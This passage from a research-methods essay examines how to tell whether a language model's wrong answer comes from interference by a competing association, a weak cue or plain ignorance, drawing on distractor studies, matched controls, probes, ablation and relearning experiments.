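| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these and background documents | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and template | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
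| Sonnet 4.6 | Template in the long prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Template in the long prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

With 20 trials, a score of 17 is consistent with a true rate of 62 to 97 per cent, and a score of 0 with a rate as high as 17 per cent. The template clearly helped Sonnet 4.5, but the differences between 17, 19 and 20 could be chance. Nobody asked Sonnet 4.6 the question alone, so its perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to the template.

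About 70 per cent of the wrong answers treated the question as one about distance, which fits a competing association between short trips and walking. In the template condition, all 17 successes described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and all three failures described it as getting the person there. Telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway worked far less often. Jo included no version of the question in which walking was right, so the results can't rule out a general push towards driving, which paired scoring would reveal.

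Jo attributes the long prompt's failure to the order of the answer. The prompt included the instruction "Lead with specifics", which may have led the model to commit to an answer before reasoning. In one test outside the main experiment, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, and ended by recommending driving. That response was not typical. With the first user profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there, so the model didn't reach the right conclusion even by the end of those answers. The long prompt also differed from the short one in dozens of ways, so removing only the instruction about specifics would test Jo's explanation better.

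### Irrelevant sentences

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem does not change the question, so the original problem serves as a control. If the model solves the original but fails the version with the added sentence, removing the sentence fixes the error. It is less clear whether the sentence makes a particular wrong answer more likely, as in interference, or distracts the model in general.

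The best-known example of a small prompt change causing errors is weaker evidence than it appears. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added one of three sentences to 225 maths problems: advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep most of their lives, or a suggested answer. They report that DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, but for the higher figure they counted a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. If 1.5 per cent is the error rate for one attempt, three attempts at each problem with no added sentence could produce at least one error on 4.4 per cent of problems.

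When each sentence was added on its own, the savings advice multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, the suggested answer doubled them, and the remark about cats had no effect. The suggested answer is the most obvious competitor of the three, but the model didn't always adopt it. In one example, the suggested answer was 175, and the model's answer changed from 171.43 to 160.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger effects with longer distractions. They added a random document, a random chat or a text written to resemble the question to problems from 11 sets of tasks. These are the average scores:

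| | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |

Adding text similar to the question lowered accuracy the most in all four models, as expected if competing associations cause errors. Accuracy also fell steadily as the added text became more similar to the question. But random text lowered accuracy considerably too. That part of the loss looks like general distraction, since an unrelated chat doesn't obviously support any particular wrong answer.

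The results for individual tasks are mixed. On questions that required combining several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 with nothing added, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with similar text, which may have contained competing facts. On competition maths, where there was no fact to look up, similar text lowered its score no more than a random document did. DeepSeek R1 did not follow this pattern. Similar text cut its maths score from 76.0 to 41.4, and on one set of document questions a random document lowered its score more than similar text did.

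In *QMFOL* (2026), which adds irrelevant rules to logic problems, the added length alone explains little of the loss in accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved 76.7 per cent of the original problems and 75.7 per cent of versions lengthened without irrelevant rules. Adding irrelevant rules caused larger losses, though these were smaller in newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Some models also include the irrelevant material in their reasoning. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added sentences to school maths problems, with one irrelevant number in each sentence, and gives examples where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 used those numbers in their calculations. In tests with images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models mentioned the distracting detail much more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Mentioning a detail doesn't prove that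 it caused the error, but these cases look more like intrusions than like general confusion.

Changing the irrelevant number would be a stronger test. If the wrong answer changes as the mistaken calculation predicts, the number is supplying a competing answer. If the wrong answers vary with no relation to the number, the sentence containing it is probably just a distraction.

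## Tests that separate interference from ignorance

A researcher who wants to know why a model got a question wrong will usually need several tests, because each one can mislead in its own way. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the famous band at the Boardwalk club with "the Beatles" instead of Oasis, and the researcher suspects the words "famous band". The three explanations predict different results:

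| Test | Ignorance | Weak cue | Interference | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | Guessing rate | Wrong, unless the control is a better cue | Right | Answers |
| Deleting the condition that points to the right answer | No change | Little change | Same top answer, but the right one loses support | Token probabilities |
| Counting intrusions | Near the baseline, unless the model has a favourite guess | Near the baseline | Well above the baseline | Answers |
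| Strengthening the competitor | Low accuracy throughout | Low accuracy throughout | High accuracy at first, then a fall | Answers |
| New cue | No gain beyond guessing | Gain | Gain if the cue favours the right answer over the competitor | Answers |
| Asking for every candidate | Right answer no more common than similar wrong ones | The same, until a better cue | Right answer usually on the list | Answers |
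| Forced choice | Guessing rate | Right, with or without the competitor | Right without the competitor, often wrong with it | Answers |
| Probe on the errors | No better than shuffled labels | Better after rewording, perhaps before | Better than shuffled labels | Internal states |
| Ablating the competitor's source | Another wrong answer | Another wrong answer | Right answer | Weights |
| Relearning | As slow as a new fact | Faster | Faster, unless the competitor slows it | Further training |

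### Matched controls and a bound on ignorance

A matched control requires the same knowledge as the original question but leaves out the wording that favors the competing answer. In this example, the researcher could ask which "group" played its first gig at the Boardwalk. One question and its control prove little, so the test needs many such pairs.

Suppose the model gets a share $c$ of the controls right and a share $x$ of the conflict items. If both kinds need the same knowledge, the model is ignorant of at most $1-c$ of the facts. Even if it gets every conflict item about those facts wrong, they make up at most $(1-c)/(1-x)$ of its errors on conflict items. The share of those errors that do not come from ignorance is therefore at least

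$$1 - \frac{1-c}{1-x} = \frac{c-x}{1-x}$$

With invented figures of $c = 0.92$ and $x = 0.41$, this is $0.51/0.59$, or 86 per cent.

Guessing makes that figure too high. On a question with two options, a model that has learned a share $k$ of the facts and guesses evenly on the rest gets $k + (1-k)/2$ right. An accuracy of 0.92 then means that it has learned $k = 2(0.92) - 1 = 0.84$ of them, and putting 0.84 in place of $c$ lowers the bound to 73 per cent. The accuracy on conflict items needs no correction, because in the worst case the competitor makes every guess wrong.

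Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the same formula as a lower bound on the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its suspected cause. The bound assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome differs between cases with and without the cause. It is exact if the cause never prevents the outcome, which here would mean that a competitor never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The 86 per cent figure is therefore the minimum share of errors that would have been right answers, including lucky guesses, without the competitor. The 73 per cent figure covers only errors on facts that the model knew.

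The first assumption is the hardest to meet. If the controls are shorter, use more familiar words or favour the model's default answer, $c$ will be too high. Paired scoring, as in the car wash scenarios, helps to detect defaults. The correction for guessing also assumes that the model has no preference between the two options. With 100 questions of each kind, the margin of sampling error around the 86 per cent would run from about 73 to 93 per cent.

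Even a bound that meets all these conditions rules out ignorance but no other cause of error. If "group" happens to be a better cue than "famous band", the control also corrects errors caused by weak cues. The bound also does not identify which individual errors the model could have avoided.

In the CLIP experiment, the model correctly named the ink colour of 20 per cent of conflicting words and 78 per cent of scrambled ones. With these figures, the formula gives almost three quarters before any correction for guessing. Scrambling left the ink and font unchanged, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a better cue for the colour.

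### Deleting the rarer condition

Another kind of test keeps the competitor and deletes whatever points to the right answer, which is the opposite of a matched control. Zhang and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2024 to detect overshadowing. They removed each token of a prompt in turn and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. If removing a token barely changes the probabilities, the model probably wasn't using it.

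For example, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio when Zhang and colleagues asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. If $X$ is the full question and $X'$ the question without "African", their 2025 version of the test compares the two for each possible answer $y$:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid X)}{P(y \mid X')}$$

A value near zero for every answer means that "African" made no difference. Both versions also give separate weight to answers that become plausible only with the full question, called escape tokens because they have escaped the overshadowing. The 2025 description is inconsistent about whether a positive or a negative total indicates a problem, so it is safer to look at the individual answers. In 2024, the test predicted errors with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms) of 42 to 84 per cent, depending on the model and task.

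If deleting a condition from a prompt leaves the output unchanged, this is better evidence that the model neglected the condition than of interference. A model that has never read about African researchers in the field would also give the same answers with or without the word "African". Some conditions are redundant, so deleting them changes nothing even when the model is right.

If interference caused the error, deleting the rarer condition should make the right answer less probable, even if the top answer stays the same. Suppose that in the interference version of the toy case, the deletion lowers the right answer's logit from 4 to 1. The competitor stays in first place, and its probability rises only from 0.59 to 0.74. But the right answer's probability falls from 0.22 to 0.014, so it goes from twenty times as probable as a bystander to equally probable. A researcher who checks only the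 top answer would wrongly conclude that the condition had no effect.

How researchers delete the condition matters too. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned values to keys, such as "KEY1 = [apple]", followed by filler and a competing assignment to a second key. To remove the evidence for the right answer, they replaced only the word "apple" with "REDACTED". This keeps the prompt's format and nearly its length, but it also makes it obvious that something is missing, which can make a model more cautious. The researchers suggest repeating the test with several kinds of deletion and relying only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

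### Counting intrusions

To count intrusions, a researcher first has to set aside the errors in which the model gave no candidate answer at all. Karim and colleagues do this with two margins. If $C$ is the set of candidate answers and $z$ a logit, then

$$\text{gate margin} = \max_{v \in C} z_v - \max_{v \notin C} z_v, \qquad \text{value margin} = z_{\text{right}} - \max_{v \in C,\ v \neq \text{right}} z_v$$

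A negative gate margin means that the model was about to write something other than a candidate, such as punctuation or a hedge. A positive gate margin with a negative value margin means that it was about to give a wrong candidate. With 256 tokens of filler, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong candidates. When Llama-3.2-3B had to recall the first of three values for a key across 2,048-token gaps, only 54 per cent of its errors were wrong candidates. The rest look more like trouble with the format or the instructions, so it would be a mistake to count them as memory failures.

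The next step is to compare the number of intrusions with a baseline, such as how often the model answers "the Beatles" when asked about clubs that cannot have been in its training data. This is better than assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely, which would give each of 49 wrong candidates 2 per cent of the errors. Real guesses are seldom that even, and a model with no information about small clubs may answer "the Beatles" every time.

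Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote questions that could serve this purpose, although they wanted to measure whether models admit ignorance. Some of their 3,000 questions are about invented people or things, some are about events after a model's training ended, and some are about very obscure true facts, though they warn that a model may know some of these facts. The questions about later events are especially useful because they have right answers, so they can also show how often a model guesses correctly.

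Intrusions well above the baseline are evidence of a competitor, but they don't show that the right answer had any support. The baseline can also be too high for the count to be useful, as in the logs where almost any wrong item had been in the slot before.

### Strengthening the competitor

If a competing association causes the errors, strengthening it should cause more of them. A researcher could test this by mentioning the Beatles once, twice or four times in unrelated sentences before the question. Sentences of the same length about something else would control for distraction.

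An error suggests interference if the model ranks the right answer first when the competitor is weak but no longer does so as the competitor gets stronger. A drop in the right answer's probability is not enough by itself, because a stronger competitor also lowers that probability when the model has not learned the answer.

When an experiment varies the competitor's strength through training, as the overshadowing experiments do, the number of statements of the rarer fact has to stay fixed. Otherwise the model may learn that fact less well as the common one becomes more frequent, and ignorance would increase along with the competitor's strength.

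### New cues and lists of candidates

A new cue can bring out an answer that the original question did not. Adding that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, for instance, might help a model recall Oasis. But it might also help a model that knows nothing about the club guess a Manchester band, so researchers should add the same hint to questions about invented Manchester clubs and see how often the model says Oasis.

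If a model recalls a fact under one prompt but not another, ignorance can usually be ruled out, but the failure could still come from either a weak cue or interference. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters and found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model in which one format elicited a fact and another did not. They copied the internal state from the successful prompt, about three quarters of the way through the network, into the failing one. This produced the correct first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when the copied state came from a different question. The successful format had therefore produced support for the particular fact. A stronger cue would have this effect, but the copied state could also have lacked a competing association.

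Repeating the fact itself leaves the same ambiguity. When Karim and colleagues restated the right assignment every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. The restatements both shortened the distance to the evidence and increased the number of times the right value was mentioned.

Asking the model for every candidate answer can reveal a correct answer that a competitor blocks, much as asking people for both responses did in memory experiments. If interference caused the error, Oasis should appear on the list even if the Beatles come first. But a long list can include the right answer by chance. If 50 bands are equally plausible, a list of ten includes the right one a fifth of the time. The test should therefore compare how often the list includes Oasis with how often it includes similar bands that are wrong answers. Telling the model to name a band "other than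 the Beatles" is less reliable than it looks, because mentioning a word can make a model more likely to repeat it.

### Forced choice

In a forced choice, the model picks from a list that includes the right answer, so a weak cue matters much less. The test is most informative when the question is asked twice, once with the competitor among the options and once with another plausible band in its place. If interference is the cause, the model should make more errors when the competitor is there. If it does well on both versions, the original error probably came from a weak cue. If it does no better than guessing on either, it probably lacks the fact.

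If the model would get a share $g$ right by guessing and actually gets a share $a$ right, the share it knows is about

$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

Setting $g$ to one divided by the number of options can make it far too low. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 83 per cent right on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with ten options, it got 41 per cent right, where chance is 10 per cent. Right and wrong options evidently differ in ways that don't depend on the question.

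Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on two-option questions. If the guessing rate is $g = 0.5$, the model seems to know 70 per cent of the facts, but if $g = 0.83$, it seems to know only 12 per cent. The higher rate may be too high for this model, because a model does not necessarily use every clue it could be trained to use. Without that training, the same Qwen model got only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Researchers should therefore measure the tested model's own guessing rate by giving it the options without the question. They can also discard questions that are too easy to guess. *BenchMarker* (2026) identifies these by having three strong models answer from the options alone and taking a majority vote.

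### Probes and their critics

Researchers can use a probe to look for the right answer in the internal states that led to an error. Ruscio and Thompson asked models questions from PopQA, a set of facts about people, books and other subjects. They trained a probe to distinguish the first token of the right answer from those of other answers to the same kind of question, such as other cities for a birthplace. When a model got a question wrong, the probe still ranked the right answer above all the alternatives in 27 to 31 per cent of cases.

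That figure means little without a comparison, because a probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed the standard check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained a second probe on random labels, which it could learn only by memorising, and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's to get a measure they called selectivity. Ruscio and Thompson trained a control probe with randomly chosen answers marked as right, and it passed the same test as their real probe in 10 to 15 per cent of cases. Their real probe could therefore detect the right answer in some of the errors, but in fewer than the raw figure implies.

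In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82 per cent of the time in six models. But only about eight colours were possible, and control probes did as well or better, so these scores are not evidence that the models encoded the colour.

A control with shuffled labels has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from some positions succeeded more often than others, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels separately within each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 main probes still beat this stricter control.

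*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control probes, which are trained on random labels, were substantially less accurate when the states came from a model with random weights. A detailed internal state seems to make even random labels easier to memorise. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the real information is missing.

Different ways of reading the same state also give different results. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment, the logit lens, a corrected version of it and the trained probe each recovered the right answer in roughly a quarter to two fifths of the errors. All three recovered it for the same error in only 10 to 16 per cent of cases, so a single probe is a poor basis for deciding that a model knew a particular fact.

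The more basic criticism is that a model may not use the information a probe can read. This also applies to the current values that probes found when models gave outdated answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected when an earlier value in a problem was corrupted. Replacing the corrupted value lowered the probe's detection rate from 96–100 to 32–39 per cent, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into smaller features. Switching off the features most aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as switching off features chosen partly by how active they were.

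The reverse also happens in image models that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that parts of these models' middle layers influenced the count even though probes could barely read it there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

### Ablation and whether it removed anything

Ablating the competing association is the most direct test of interference, provided that removing a random part of the same size has less effect and the model still answers other questions correctly. Researchers also need to confirm that they removed the association. They often use a probe to find a direction in the residual stream, delete that direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the direction can leave the information in place.

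Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the information read by a probe was deleted from the network's state, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. In one case, accuracy was 98.7 per cent before the deletion and 98.8 per cent with the new probe. The simplest explanation is that the network stores the information more than once. If a state holds the same bit in two places, as $(y, y)$, deleting the first leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. The deletion therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the information, because a network that relies on the first copy will fail and one that relies on the second will be unaffected.

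Jiang therefore kept deleting directions until no new probe of this kind could beat chance, then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the full deletion lowered accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, and the random deletion lowered it by under 3 per cent. A test for interference should likewise include training a new probe for the competitor after the ablation. If the new probe still detects the competitor and the error persists, the test hasn't ruled out interference.

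Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state just before the model turned it into logits. They lowered the support for the strongest wrong answer to the level typical of runners-up when the model answers correctly. This produced the right first token in only 3 to 8 per cent of failures. Raising the right answer's support to its typical level in correct answers worked in 83 to 92 per cent, and random edits of the same size worked in less than 1 per cent.

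Raising the right answer fixed errors, but this is weak evidence that the models knew the answers, because the researchers supplied them. The same edit would also fix errors caused by ignorance, and it worked no better on errors where the logit lens had found the right answer. Lowering the competitor is the relevant test, and its poor results suggest that a single strong competitor causes few of these errors. The models answered only 14 to 28 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of their errors probably came from ignorance or weak cues. The test could still miss some interference, because a right answer with modest support may rank below even a typical runner-up, and other wrong answers may draw on the same association.

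These models were biased towards common words. The average final state favoured the chosen wrong answer in 67 to 82 per cent of failures, and this bias was related to how often words occur in ordinary text. But removing the direction associated with frequency produced the right answer in only 2 to 5 per cent of failures.

### Relearning

People relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus called the difference savings, and it can reveal a memory that a recall test misses. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) explains that an animal whose conditioned response has disappeared also acquires it again faster than before, so the original learning was not entirely lost.

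Zhou (2026) applied the method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium, and trained copies of the model in three different ways. One copy learned the fact. A control copy read about Myrorak and about zoridium but never about the two together. The third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on other new facts until much of the first copy's advantage had disappeared. Zhou then taught each copy the right answer.

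Zhou measured the log-odds of the right answer among eight candidates. If $L(u)$ is its value after $u$ updates to the model, the gain is $L(u) - L(0)$, and the savings are

$$S = \text{average gain after learning} - \text{average gain in the control}$$

with the averages taken over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Subtracting $L(0)$ takes out each copy's starting level. On the 192 facts that Zhou had reserved for the final test, $S$ was 0.18, which means that the odds rose about 19 per cent more. The savings were positive in all three runs. In terms of training, the earlier learning saved about 0.7 of the 3.7 to 4 updates that the model needed for a completely new fact, or 18 per cent.

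The copy that had learned a wrong answer did no better than the control, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't explain the savings. That copy may even have needed slightly more updates, as a competing answer would cause, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

Savings in relearning are evidence that a model stored something, but they don't show whether recall failed because of a weak cue or interference. Zhou's result is also limited to one small model that had only partly forgotten the facts. The copy that had learned them still had a lead when relearning began, and Zhou could adjust for it only approximately.

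Faster relearning can also come from a model retaining something more general than the fact. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another until they had lost the first. The models relearned the lost language 14 per cent faster than models that had never heard it. But the surviving traces were mainly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. When the researchers replaced those layers, the advantage disappeared. They needed a further comparison with models that had first learned a related language to check that the traces came from the lost language in particular.

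This is a serious problem for models already in use, since nobody can create a copy that never read about the Boardwalk. A researcher could train one copy on the true fact and another on an equally plausible false one, such as the claim that Blur played its first gig there. If the copies trained on true facts learned faster across many such pairs, the original model had probably already stored some of those facts. The false facts would have to be as plausible to the model as the true ones, which is difficult to check.

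### When to call an error interference

Researchers without access to the weights can still make a good case for interference. They need questions that the model answers well in matched controls, after correction for guessing, but badly when the competitor is present. Most of the wrong answers should be the competitor, at a rate well above the baseline from questions whose answers the model can't know. Accuracy should also fall as the competitor gets stronger, while the wording that points to the right answer stays the same. This last condition distinguishes interference from a weak cue. A forced-choice test, run with and without the competitor, can strengthen the case.

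Some hosted models provide token probabilities, which show how the right answer compares with bystanders. Probing and ablation require access to the network itself. Researchers with that access can skip varying the competitor's strength if a selective ablation brings out the right answer. Relearning requires control over training, and a hosted fine-tuning service may not allow the small, measured updates that Zhou used.

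"Undetermined" is the right verdict when a control changes the cue as well as the competitor, when an ablation also damages correct answers, or when the tests disagree. It is also the right verdict when the model fails the control and no cue or forced choice brings out the right answer, because the researcher may not have found the right cue. Ignorance is easier to establish for invented facts than for real ones. Most of these tests measure rates over many questions, so the cause of a single wrong answer from a closed model will usually remain undetermined, even when the competitor seems obvious.
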